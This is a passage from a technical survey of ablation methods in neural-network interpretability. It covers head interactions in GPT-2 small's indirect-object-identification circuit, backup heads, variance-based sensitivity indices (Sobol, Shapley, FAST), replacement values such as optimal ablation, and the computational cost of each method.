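| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
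| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Restoring L9H9 alone has a larger effect than restoring any other single head, but ablating it in the intact network has only about a ninth of that effect. L9H6 copies the right name, yet removing it makes the model predict that name more strongly, so the rest of the network more than compensates for its loss. By NIE, L9H6 ranks 142nd of 144 heads, just above the two negative name movers.

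Switching to denoising would correct these ranks but make others worse. The three name movers have the highest PIEs, but the nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads fall close to zero because the corrupted sentence lacks the repeated name they respond to. All nine rank in the top 26 heads by NIE, but only L5H5 does by PIE. Neither ranking recovers the circuit, although the two could complement each other. The top of the denoising list would be a better source for a primary co-ablation set than the single-ablation list, where L9H9 is 12th.

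### Why close prompts give small interactions

The curvature formula for two heads also covers a head and its bypass. If δ_M and δ_B are the differences between their clean and corrupted outputs, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here H̄ is averaged over the parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B, whose corners are the residual stream states in the four runs. The proof applies the fundamental theorem of calculus once along each side. INT is therefore at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the largest curvature in the parallelogram. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

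Noising and denoising should therefore rank heads similarly when the prompts differ little. The rank correlations between NIE and PIE over all heads fit this prediction.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | intermediate | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
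| Span of years | a different starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Span of years | a different starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The last two rows may exaggerate the problem. A larger model has more heads with almost no effect on the task, and a rank correlation gives their order as much weight as the order of the important heads. Comparing only the heads with sizeable effects would be more informative.

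Additivity also depends on how a network's weights were produced. Tracr compiles small programs into transformer weights, and researchers test interpretability methods on its output because they know the true algorithm. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effect of one component seldom depends on another. A method that assumes additivity could therefore do very well on these networks but fail on trained ones.

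### Interactions inside the IOI circuit

On the same 1,000 sentence pairs, ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Whether the 118 heads outside the circuit help or harm depends on the base state. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

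The pairwise terms show that the circuit is not close to additive, even though the published single effects of its 26 heads add up to 5.66, only 19% more than their joint effect of 4.75.

S-inhibition heads take input from duplicate token, previous token and induction heads. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that feeds it, ablating both has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. Ablating one head already disrupts the path they share, so ablating the other does less further damage. The largest of these interactions is −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5.

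All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have joint effects above the sum of their separate effects. The negative name movers do less harm when the S-inhibition heads are ablated. For example, ablating L8H6 changes the effect of L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62. When the name movers are ablated, L10H7 becomes helpful, with an effect of +0.27, as one would expect of a head that suppresses whatever the name movers copy.

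The 36 serial interactions sum to −3.49 and the other eight to +2.62, so they partly cancel. The sum of the single effects can therefore be only moderately wrong for a large group even when the interactions are large. Although this sum roughly matches the joint effect of the whole circuit, adding single effects would still give large errors for subgroups.

MLP layers interact too. In the span-of-years task, ablating the second MLP layer of GPT-2 small (MLP1) lowers the metric by 0.374 and ablating the third (MLP2) lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891. Earlier work had described the first four MLP layers mostly as a chain. In a pure chain, every joint effect would be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, so MLP2 seems to duplicate part of what its neighbours do.

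### Which backups respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether each documented backup head has a larger effect when the name mover heads are ablated. Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Gong and colleagues.

| Head | Behaviour | Effect with name movers in place | Change with name movers out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | like a name mover | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| L10H1 | like a name mover | 0.11 | +0.02 |
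| L9H0 | like a name mover | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | like a name mover | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| L10H2 | copies both names | 0.05 | +0.26 |
| L11H9 | copies both names | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| L9H7 | attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit | 0.34 | +0.03 |
| L11H2 | attends to the first "John" and raises its logit | −0.36 | +0.60 |

Three of the four heads that behave most like name movers gain almost nothing. More than half of the total gain comes from L11H2, which harms the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed.

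The two papers' averages conflict less than their results for individual heads. In Gong and colleagues' zero-ablation experiment, the average effect of a backup rose by 0.06, from 0.046 to 0.102. In the table the average gain is 0.13, or 0.07 without L11H2. In both papers, therefore, the backups gain effect as a group. L10H6, the only backup that Gong and colleagues describe individually, is also the only name-mover-like head in the table with a clear gain.

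The architecture explains part of the remaining disagreement. L9H0 and L9H7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so their outputs can't change when the name movers fail. Only the way later layers respond to those outputs can change. The disagreement over L10H10 and L10H1 remains unexplained.

The choice of ablation operator could affect whether backup heads activate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each name mover's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, so the ablated heads may still have written some name into the residual stream. If a backup responds to the absence of any copied name, this replacement could keep it inactive, while zeroing would activate it. The CoAx ranking held up under resample ablation, but that test drew its replacements from ordinary IOI sentences and measured only the ranking.

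The metrics differ as well. CoAx measures changes over the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup's squared effect lies along the difference between the two names. A head can therefore rank high in CoAx without gaining any effect on the logit difference. Wang and colleagues first labelled the backups by another criterion, their direct contribution after the knockout. A head whose direct contribution grows may show no larger ablation effect if other heads compensate for its removal.

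Running both operators on the same sentences and reporting the change in logit difference for every head would show which explanation is right. For now, there is good evidence that the group is redundant with the name movers, but the label "backup" is not reliable for individual heads.

### Measurements in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

There are few direct measurements of interactions in language models larger than GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Khemais made some on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five IOI sentence pairs with different names. For each pair, a greedy search built a circuit of up to six heads or MLP layers whose clean values restored the right answer in a corrupted run. Three of the five circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer. Khemais zeroed the outputs of the first head and first MLP layer found, separately and together, and divided the interaction by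 the sum of the sizes of the two single effects.

The relative interactions were 0.066, 0.124 and 0.327. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in the first case and larger in the other two, and Khemais found no rule that predicts the sign. These results can't be used to estimate the typical size of interactions, because they cover only three component pairs, each tested on a single pair of prompts, and the search chose components that matter for the task. They show that interactions are not limited to GPT-2 small.

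Khemais's other tests gave mixed results, and one hints at redundancy. For the names Anna and Mike, patching six heads fully restored the clean answer, but zeroing the same six left 76% of the difference between the model's responses to the two prompts. Those heads are enough to produce the behaviour, but the model can apparently produce most of it without them.

Khemais compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating parts of several layers at once, using five small transformers that had learned a synthetic lookup task. The first adds up the direct contributions of the ablated parts in the intact run. The second ablates one layer's parts at a time and adds up the measured effects, which include the responses of later layers. The median error was 0.30 logits for the first method and 0.59 for the second, which was less accurate in 63% of 1,440 measurements, presumably because later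 layers respond differently when several layers are ablated at once. These networks have only four layers and no final normalisation, so the result may not carry over to language models.

Researchers still have to run joint ablations to measure interactions. A bound computed from the weights alone could in theory replace these measurements. Khemais derives part of such a bound for attention, but the version that uses only weights overestimates the response of a single head by four to six orders of magnitude.

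### When the sum can be trusted

Khemais's relative measure makes it possible to compare results from all three papers. The GPT-2 rows below apply it to the published effects.

| Model | Parts | Joint effect against the sum | Relative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | head and MLP layer, three cases | smaller once, larger twice | 7%, 12%, 33% |
| GPT-2 small | S-inhibition head L8H6 and induction head L5H5 | smaller | 22% |
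| GPT-2 small | MLP1 and MLP2 | larger | 24% |
| GPT-2 small | IOI circuit and all other heads | smaller | 41% |
| GPT-2 small | name movers and backups | larger | 124% |

Summing the effects of individual components overstates their joint effect when one feeds another and understates it when one can replace another. The error is often moderate for two components but can be much larger for groups, since the backups for a group of name mover heads matter little until the whole group fails.

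Additivity is a better approximation when the prompts are close, but patching then removes less of the mechanism. With the two names swapped, noising and denoising nearly agree on the IOI heads, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. The swapped sentence also repeats a name, so patching from it leaves much of the duplicate-detection signal in place, which partly explains why the interactions are small.

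Random sets of heads are roughly additive because they almost never trigger the full repair. A random set of 11 heads from GPT-2 small includes all three name movers only about once in 3,000 draws. Random sets are not additive in every network. The additive fits to ResNets in the previous section left nearly half of the variance unexplained, although those experiments removed hundreds or thousands of filters at once.

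Researchers want to ablate circuits rather than random sets of heads. They group heads into a circuit because the heads pass information to each other or do the same job, and these are the two relationships for which the sum of the individual effects is the worst estimate of the joint effect.

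## Which states of the network the score averages over

How much an interaction contributes to a variance index depends on how often the masks trigger it. A backup head makes no difference until the heads it can replace are ablated, and the experimenter decides how often that happens. The examples so far ablated each component independently with probability 1/2. Let ε be any other probability, the same for every component, with the draws still independent.

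### The same network at different ablation rates

The metric of the OR network is 0 only when both components are out, which has probability ε², so its variance is ε²(1 − ε²). With A present the average metric is 1, and with A ablated it is 1 − ε. These two averages have a variance of ε³(1 − ε). Dividing the second variance by the first gives

S_A = S_B = ε / (1 + ε) and S_AB = (1 − ε) / (1 + ε).

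The AND network is the mirror image, so its formulas have 1 − ε in place of ε.

| ε | OR: S_A, S_B | OR: S_AB | AND: S_A, S_B | AND: S_AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

A claim that interactions account for some share of the variance is therefore hard to interpret without the ablation rate. The XOR network's first-order indices also change with the rate, from 0 at ε = 0.5 to 0.39 each at ε = 0.1, so an additive score explains none of the variance at the first rate and 78% at the second. In an additive network, the rate makes no difference because every variance term has the same factor ε(1 − ε), which cancels.

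The rate can also reverse a ranking. In the pruning example, 3 points survive as long as A or B works and 1 point needs C. For any ε, the total index is

T_i = ε(1 − ε) E[D_i²] / Var f,

where D_i is again the effect of component i in a random base state. D_A is 3 when B is out and 0 otherwise, so E[D_A²] = 9ε, while D_C is always 1. The total index therefore ranks A above C only if ε is greater than 1/9. The first-order index uses the square of the average effect, (3ε)², and switches at 1/3. Low rates give the right advice for removing one component (take A or B), and high rates give the right advice for removing two (take C and one of the others).

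Setting ε to the share of components one plans to remove fails here for a single removal, because at ε = 1/3 the first-order index gives a tie and the total index would lead one to remove C.

Redundancy among many components is detectable only at a high ablation rate. Masks that ablate 5% of heads remove all three name movers once in 8,000 draws, compared with once in eight for masks that ablate half. In the earlier case where any one of ten heads is enough for a behaviour, ablating 90% of heads would remove all ten in 35% of masks.

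### Rare ablations give squared single effects

At very low rates, the random-mask index turns into something familiar. Write the metric as its intact value minus the Möbius terms of the ablated components:

f(m) = f(0) − Σ_i Δ_i m_i − Σ_{i<j} J_ij m_i m_j − …

Each m_i has variance ε(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. A product of two or more entries equals 1 with probability ε² at most, so its variance and its covariances with the other terms are of order ε² or smaller. Therefore

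Var f = ε Σ_j Δ_j² + terms of order ε².

The first-order term of component i has variance ε(1 − ε)(E[D_i])². As ε falls, the other components are almost always present, and E[D_i] approaches Δ_i. Dividing and letting ε go to 0 gives

S_i → Δ_i² / Σ_j Δ_j²,

as long as at least one Δ_j is nonzero. T_i has the same limit, because E[D_i²] approaches Δ_i². Squared one-at-a-time effects are thus a special case of the random-mask index, in which ablations almost never coincide.

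The condition matters for the OR network, where both single effects are zero. All the variance then comes from terms of order ε², and the pair's share of it approaches 1 as ε falls. This no longer holds if any component has a nonzero single effect. In the pruning example, C's index approaches 1 as ε falls and the indices of A and B approach 0, which agrees with single ablation.

With 144 heads, ablation has to be very rare before masks seldom remove more than one head. At ε = 0.01, 42% of masks remove two or more. At ε = 0.001 fewer than 1% do, but 87% remove nothing and so provide no new information. Measuring the 144 effects directly is a better way to obtain this limit. Random masks are worth running only at rates where components often fail together, which puts the network in an unusual state.

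### Independent masks and unfamiliar states

The objection to unusual states is that performance can fall for two reasons, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion means that later layers lose information they use. Spoofing means that the replacement value supplies false information, so the model responds as if the prompt were different, or receives signals that contradict each other in ways that never occurred in training.

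Suppose a model has to choose between two labels and relies on one component for the answer. Without that component's information, the model does best by giving each label a probability of 1/2, for a logarithmic loss of 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from an input with the other label, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the component's information helps the model. A mask that replaces 72 heads can introduce many more contradictions than a mask that replaces one.

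Single ablation can also put the network in unrealistic states. Li and Janson point out that one can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention creates a combination of values that the network would practically never produce. They add that such combinations only matter if later layers respond to the difference. Random masks therefore differ from single ablation only in the degree of this problem.

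Training the network with dropout, which zeroes random units, would expose it to masked states, and later layers would learn to treat a zero as missing information. However, Li and Janson note that retraining produces a different model, and that dropout trains the network to spread each computation over many components. The index would fairly measure the retrained network, but that network's behaviour would be harder to attribute to individual components.

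### Realistic activations and dependence

The alternative is to vary the prompts and treat the resulting activations as the inputs of a variance analysis. The score then averages only over states that the network reaches. But the activations depend on one another, and the standard variance decomposition assumes independent inputs.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show what goes wrong with the simplest possible function. Let x_1 and x_2 be standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and let f = β_1 x_1 + β_2 x_2. The usual recipe gives

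f_1 = (β_1 + β_2 ρ) x_1 and f_2 = (β_2 + β_1 ρ) x_2,

and what remains is an "interaction" of −β_2 ρ x_1 − β_1 ρ x_2, although the function is additive. With both weights equal to 1 and ρ = 0.8, the variances of the three terms add up to 2.44 times the variance of f.

A generalised Hoeffding decomposition accommodates dependent inputs by requiring each term to be uncorrelated only with the terms of its own subsets. Owen and Prieur object that importance measures built on it can give a variable a negative score, so a variable that has no effect on the function can outrank one that does. They also object that the joint density must stay above some fixed fraction of the product of the separate densities, a condition that even correlated normal variables violate.

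The same is true of any distribution with holes, meaning combinations of values that never occur. Owen and Prieur give the example of describing a sea turtle by whether it is male and whether it is bearing eggs, since no turtle is both.

### Shapley effects

In 2014 Owen proposed a different way to divide the variance among the inputs. The value of a set of inputs u is the variance they explain, Var(E[Y | X_u]), and the Shapley effects are the inputs' Shapley values under this definition, divided by Var Y. They are never negative, add up to 1, and can be defined even when the input distribution has holes. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, argued for using them with dependent inputs, where first-order and total indices can mislead even when both are reported.

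With independent inputs, a Shapley effect is the first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction involving the input, so it lies between S_i and T_i. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) concludes that Shapley effects are needed only when the gap between S_i and T_i is large or the inputs are dependent. For random masks, which are independent by design, their benefit is mostly a tidier summary, and one number per component does not separate the component's own effect from its interactions. For this reason, Rabitti and Borgonovo extend Shapley effects to groups of inputs in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*.

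An example adapted from *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows what the scores mean when components' outputs are dependent. The outputs of two heads, A and B, are standard normal with correlation ρ = 0.8 across prompts, and the metric is Y = A. Later layers ignore B.

Knowing A explains all of the variance. Knowing only B gives a prediction of ρB, which explains ρ² = 0.64 of the variance. B therefore contributes 0.64 when added first and nothing when added after A, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.32, and A gets the remaining 0.68. The total index is the share of Y's variance that remains when the other head is held fixed, which is 1 − ρ² = 0.36 for A and 0 for B.

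| Score | A (used) | B (ignored) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Total index | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Activation-resampling index, random partner prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first-order index of A is larger than its total index, which is impossible with independent inputs. Shapley effects always sum to the output variance, but they assign about a third of it to a head whose removal changes nothing. If the correlation were perfect, each head would get half.

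Owen and Prieur defend this property with an extreme case. Let f = 10⁶x_1 + x_2, where x_1 is always 10⁶ times x_2. The two variables get equal Shapley effects, which Owen and Prieur find reasonable because f is a function of either one alone. That is right for predicting f from a measurement. But setting x_1 to zero while leaving x_2 unchanged changes f a trillion times as much as doing the reverse, and ablation is this kind of experiment.

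### What the remedies do to a real network

For a fixed set of weights, the prompt determines all of a transformer's activations. This is an extreme form of dependence, in which the remedies for correlated inputs become degenerate.

If each head's output vector differs at least slightly from prompt to prompt across 1,000 prompts, any one head's vector identifies the prompt, and with it the metric, so every head has a first-order index of 1. The other heads' vectors also identify the prompt, so the remaining head can't vary when they are held fixed, and every total index is 0. Owen and Prieur prove that inputs which determine each other have equal Shapley effects, so each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would get 1/144, whatever it does.

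In practice, analysts replace exact conditioning with a coarser version. Bachoc uses nearest neighbours, pooling observations with similar known inputs. This would give the heads different scores, but the scores would depend on which activations count as similar, and the network's weights don't determine that.

Conditional resampling has the same weakness. It replaces a component's activation with a draw from the values compatible with all the others, so the network stays within the distribution of states that real inputs produce. But if a turtle has eggs, the only compatible sex is female, so resampling its sex changes nothing. Li and Janson argue that internal components so nearly determine each other's values that it often makes no sense to require the network to stay on the distribution.

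The causal method of Saha and colleagues, which traces variance to independent noise terms, has a related problem. They compare the method to a relay race in which runner B, who receives the baton late from runner A, is responsible only for any delay B adds. In a transformer run without dropout, heads add no noise of their own, so the method would attribute all the variance to the prompt and none to the heads.

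Samples from the realistic distribution aren't enough to separate the components' effects. That requires interventions, which create unrealistic states. Choosing replacement values from similar prompts, as Guo and colleagues do, makes these states less unrealistic, but it also removes less of the component's information.

### Zero, mean and optimal replacement values

Ablating one component at a time avoids having to choose how many others to remove, but the experimenter must still choose a value to replace the component's output. In a small experiment on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, an independent researcher looked for the attention head that drives one feature in the residual stream after layer 12. The feature is a direction that becomes active when a word or phrase recurs. Zeroing head 3 of that layer reduced the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its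 mean increased it by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% increase, from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed.

These numbers come from one run on one layer, but a plausible explanation is that zeroing removes a head's average output along with its variation. The researcher measured the feature just after the head adds to the stream, so losing that constant vector can shift the feature's activity on every prompt. The mean may also be biased, because every reference prompt contained a repetition, which may have left a trace in it.

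Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm. If M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, and M(x, a) its prediction with the component's output set to a, the constant is

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where L is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

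The constant a* has the lowest average loss of all replacements that carry no information about the input. Any such replacement, fixed or random, is drawn independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of constants, and no constant has a lower loss than a*. Li and Janson infer that any loss above this minimum under another method is due to spoofing, since a* conveys no more about the input than the other replacements do.

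One study compared six ways of replacing a component's output on the IOI task, for all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The counterfactual replacement uses the component's output on a partner prompt with different random names, and the counterfactual mean averages the output over such prompts.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
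|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 18% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual mean | 32% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

By this argument, most of what zero ablation measures for a typical component is spoofing. Part of the difference between mean and resample ablation follows from arithmetic. For squared error and a linear response, replacing a value with a random draw produces twice the expected error of replacing it with its mean. The divergence is nearly quadratic for small changes, so resampling should produce about twice as much divergence as mean ablation, and the medians are consistent with that. This arithmetic doesn't explain the gap between mean and optimal ablation, which probably arises because later layers respond nonlinearly.

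The replacement also affects which circuits score well. On the IOI task, optimal ablation allowed a 1,000-edge circuit with 32% less loss than counterfactual replacement did, 62% less than the mean and 88% less than resampling. With the older replacements, a search found circuits that were smaller than the IOI circuit researchers had worked out by hand and had 84% to 85% less loss. The best circuit of the same size as the handmade one had only 29% less loss under optimal ablation. Li and Janson take this smaller gap as support for optimal ablation, assuming that the handmade circuit contains most of the parts that matter.

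Optimal ablation also gave sharper results on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The experiment hides the subject of a statement, restores the original output of a block of layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Hiding the subject with an optimal constant instead of random noise raised the peak recovery for attention layers at the last token from 20.2% to 42.6%, and lowered the average recovery for a group of apparently irrelevant layers from 7.0% to 1.7%.

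One drawback of the method is that the divergence has no sign, so a negative name mover scores like a helpful head. Another is that a component may have no neutral value if it always conveys something definite.

More seriously, an optimised constant could activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use. Li and Janson concede this but doubt that models contain many dormant mechanisms, because the redundancy would waste capacity. Evidence of self-repair in GPT-2 small weakens their argument. If some constant value for a name mover's output activates other heads that can copy the name, the optimisation will tend to find that value and understate the name mover's importance in normal operation.

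When researchers ablate several heads together, the best constant for replacing one head depends on which others are ablated. If they optimise the constants again for every set of heads, the joint effect and the single effects use different replacements, and some of the apparent interaction may come from the change in constants. With random masks, they would need either thousands of separate optimisations or one set of constants fitted across all masks, which would no longer be optimal for any particular mask.

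### Matching the distribution to the question

Sensitivity analysts have long identified the type of question they are asking before choosing an index. Iooss and Prieur distinguish, among others, finding inputs that one can fix without losing anything from finding inputs whose uncertainty is most worth reducing. They conclude that Shapley effects suit the first purpose but not quite the second. Even for the first, a Shapley effect near zero shows that an input is safe to fix, but a large one doesn't show that it is unsafe, as the example of the ignored head B shows.

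When the goal is to explain normal operation, the intact network is the base state and the main choice is what value to substitute for an ablated component. An optimal constant, or the component's value on a closely matched prompt, introduces less false information than zero. Redundancy still matters to the explanation, but a few joint ablations of groups suspected of redundancy reveal it with less disruption than random masks do.

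For pruning, the relevant states are the partly pruned networks that lead to the final one, and some search methods already measure effects in such states. ACDC, an automated circuit search, tries removing each edge in turn and leaves it out if the loss rises by less than a threshold. It therefore measures each effect with the previously rejected edges already gone. Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling keeps an estimate of the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit and uses these estimates to draw random masks. As the probabilities approach 0 or 1, the masks concentrate around one circuit.

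On the IOI task, with counterfactual replacement, Li and Janson used this method to find a circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss. This result is only suggestive because the two methods differ in more than their base states, but it is consistent with the pruning example, where no single ablation rate was right for every number of removals.

Random masks are most clearly appropriate for predicting how a network will behave after damage. If components will fail independently at a known rate, masks drawn at that rate are the target distribution, so it does not matter that the network was not trained with them. The rate should match the expected damage, although COAR's weights, fitted at one rate, lost accuracy only gradually at slightly higher rates. If whole layers will fail together, the masks should remove whole layers.

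The measures for dependent inputs suit someone who wants to monitor a network without changing it. A monitor attached to head B would predict the output with a correlation of 0.8, even though ablating B doesn't change the output.

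## What the indices cost and how noisy they are

Estimating Sobol indices takes far more runs than measuring the one-at-a-time effects Δ_i. A full decomposition has a term for every subset of components, so analysts usually compute only a few indices per input, as Saltelli, Annoni and colleagues (2010) observe in *Variance based sensitivity analysis of model output*. The usual choice is the first-order and total index for each input.

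### Two matrices and an exchange of columns

The standard sampling design needs N(n + 2) runs for both sets of indices. *A Predictive Discrete-Continuum Multiscale Model of Plasticity With Quantified Uncertainty* (2020), an engineering paper on how materials deform, sets it out step by step. For masks, the steps are:

1. Draw two matrices of random masks, A and B, each with N rows (one mask per row) and n columns (one per component).
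2. For each component i, copy A and replace the copy's i-th column with the i-th column of B. Call the result A⁽ⁱ⁾.
3. Run the network on every row of A, B and the n copies.

Row j of A and row j of A⁽ⁱ⁾ can differ only in component i, so the squared-difference identity gives the total index:

T_i ≈ Σ_j (f(A_j) − f(A⁽ⁱ⁾_j))² / (2N Var f).

Row j of B and row j of A⁽ⁱ⁾ have only component i's state in common. If that component matters, the two outputs tend to be high together or low together, and their average product is Var f_i + f_∅². Rows of A and B have nothing in common, so their average product is just f_∅². Subtracting one from the other gives the first-order index:

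S_i ≈ Σ_j f(B_j) (f(A⁽ⁱ⁾_j) − f(A_j)) / (N Var f).

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so n = 156. Ablating them one at a time takes 157 runs per prompt, while the matrix design with N = 1,000 takes 158,000. For the image model that Shah and colleagues divided into 82,944 weight rows, one-at-a-time ablation takes 82,945 runs and the matrix design takes about 83 million. Their regression on random ablations used 200,000 runs for the same model.

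Masks need fewer runs than continuous inputs because exchanging an entry between A and B often leaves the mask unchanged. For example, if a row of A is (0, 1, 1) and the same row of B is (1, 1, 0), exchanging the second entry changes nothing, because both rows have a 1 there. If each component is present half the time, half of all exchanges reproduce a mask that the network has already run, and skipping them cuts the number of runs from 158,000 to about 80,000.

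Averaging over prompts need not multiply the number of runs either. An analyst can use a new prompt for each row, as long as row j uses the same prompt in every matrix. The squared differences then estimate the variance that involves component i, averaged over prompts, and comparing A with B estimates the average total variance. The 158,000 runs then cover 1,000 prompts instead of one, but they don't give reliable indices for any single prompt.

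### One frequency for each component

FAST, the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, replaces the random sample with points along a single curve. Cukier, Fortuin and colleagues (1973), in *Study of the Sensitivity of Coupled Reaction Systems to Uncertainties*, developed the theory for chemical reactions with uncertain rates. Every input depends on one number s through

x_i = G_i(sin(ω_i s)),

where ω_i is a frequency assigned to input i and G_i is a function that gives the input its intended distribution. As s increases, the inputs oscillate at different speeds, and the curve passes through many combinations of them. If no frequency is a sum of integer multiples of the others, the curve eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point of the cube, and averages along it equal averages over the cube.

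A computer can't follow an infinite curve, so analysts use whole-number frequencies. The curve then closes after s has covered a range of 2π, and they run the model at equally spaced points along it. Saltelli and Bolado (1998), in *An alternative way to compute Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (FAST)*, explain how to read the indices from the output's Fourier spectrum. Let P_k be the output's power at frequency k, the sum of the squared sine and cosine coefficients. The first-order index is the share of the power at ω_i and its multiples, called harmonics:

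S_i = Σ_p P_{pω_i} / Σ_k P_k.

This works because a term that depends only on x_i repeats whenever sin(ω_i s) does, so it contains only frequencies that are multiples of ω_i. An interaction between inputs i and j appears at sums and differences such as ω_i + ω_j. If one of these coincides with a multiple of ω_k, the formula wrongly counts the interaction as part of input k's effect. Sampling too few points along the curve causes a similar confusion, called aliasing, because a fast oscillation then looks identical to a slow one. Avoiding it takes at least 2ω_max + 1 runs, where ω_max is the highest frequency in the set.

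Analysts therefore want frequencies that are low but don't interfere with each other, and with many inputs they can't have both. The published sets that Saltelli and Bolado used avoid interference up to fourth order. They need at least 79 runs for 5 inputs, 251 for 8 and 495 for 11.

A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of runs FAST needs for more inputs. A three-way interaction can appear at ω_i + ω_j − ω_k, which avoids a fourth input's frequency ω_l only if ω_i − ω_k differs from ω_l − ω_j. All n(n − 1)/2 differences between frequencies must therefore be distinct, which requires ω_max to exceed n(n − 1)/2. For 156 components, FAST needs at least 24,183 runs. For 82,944 it needs at least 6.9 billion, compared with 83 million for the matrix design, which also gives the total indices. The actual requirement is probably several times higher, since for 11 inputs this bound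 is only 113 runs.

FAST needs few model runs when there are few inputs. On a model of radioactive waste leaking from an underground store, with 12 uncertain inputs, Saltelli and Bolado needed 587 runs for FAST and between 13,312 and 53,248 for Sobol's sampling method, and the results broadly agreed. But on a test function with five equally important inputs, where interactions make up 48% of the variance, FAST overestimated the first-order indices at every sample size. Users of FAST considered it suitable when the first-order indices sum to at least 0.6. The ResNets from the earlier regression experiments fall just short of that, with estimated sums of 0.53 and 0.57.

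### Total indices from low frequencies

Extended FAST also estimates total indices. Pujol's R function *fast99* implements the version that Saltelli, Tarantola and Chan published in 1999. This version uses a separate curve for each input. On the curve for input i, ω_i is high and the other inputs have much lower frequencies. Variance involving input i then appears near ω_i or one of its harmonics, while the low end of the spectrum contains only the variance due to the other inputs. T_i is 1 minus the low-frequency share of the total variance.

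The other inputs can share frequencies because they don't need to be told apart. This avoids the shortage of frequencies, but n curves of N points take nN runs, about as many as the matrix design requires.

FAST also suits smooth changes better than on-off masks. Suppose the experimenter ablates component i whenever sin(ω_i s) is positive. The component's state is a square wave, with 10% of its power above the fourth harmonic. If the experimenter instead scales the component's output smoothly between full strength and its replacement value, with every strength equally likely, the input is a triangle wave with only 0.2% of its power above that harmonic.

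In extended FAST, this difference can be larger than the indices. A common setting gives the other inputs frequencies of at most ω_i/8 and counts all variance at frequencies above ω_i/2 as involving input i. If the other inputs are on-off masks at ω_i/8 and the metric is additive, a component that does nothing could get a total index of 0.10 from their higher harmonics. The average index in an additive network with 156 components is only 0.006.

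However, smooth scaling measures a slightly different quantity, the metric's sensitivity to weakening a component, including states in which the component is half present. The higher harmonics also return if the metric changes abruptly at some strength. The Fourier expansion from the section on signed scores, which has no harmonics, is better for on-off masks.

### Cheaper estimates and what they lose

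**Grouping.** Sobol′ defined indices for groups, which an analyst can compute by exchanging all of a group's columns between A and B at once. If each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers is a group, computing the indices for all 24 takes 26,000 runs at N = 1,000. A group's total index is at least as large as that of any member, so if it is near zero, the whole group is unimportant under this mask distribution. If it is large, the analyst can split the group and repeat the procedure to find which members matter.

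Ablating each layer as a unit takes the same amount of computation but is a different experiment. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains a name mover head and a negative name mover head, whose effects could cancel, so removing the whole layer could change the logit difference very little even though both heads matter. Exchanging columns avoids this cancellation because each head keeps its own random state.

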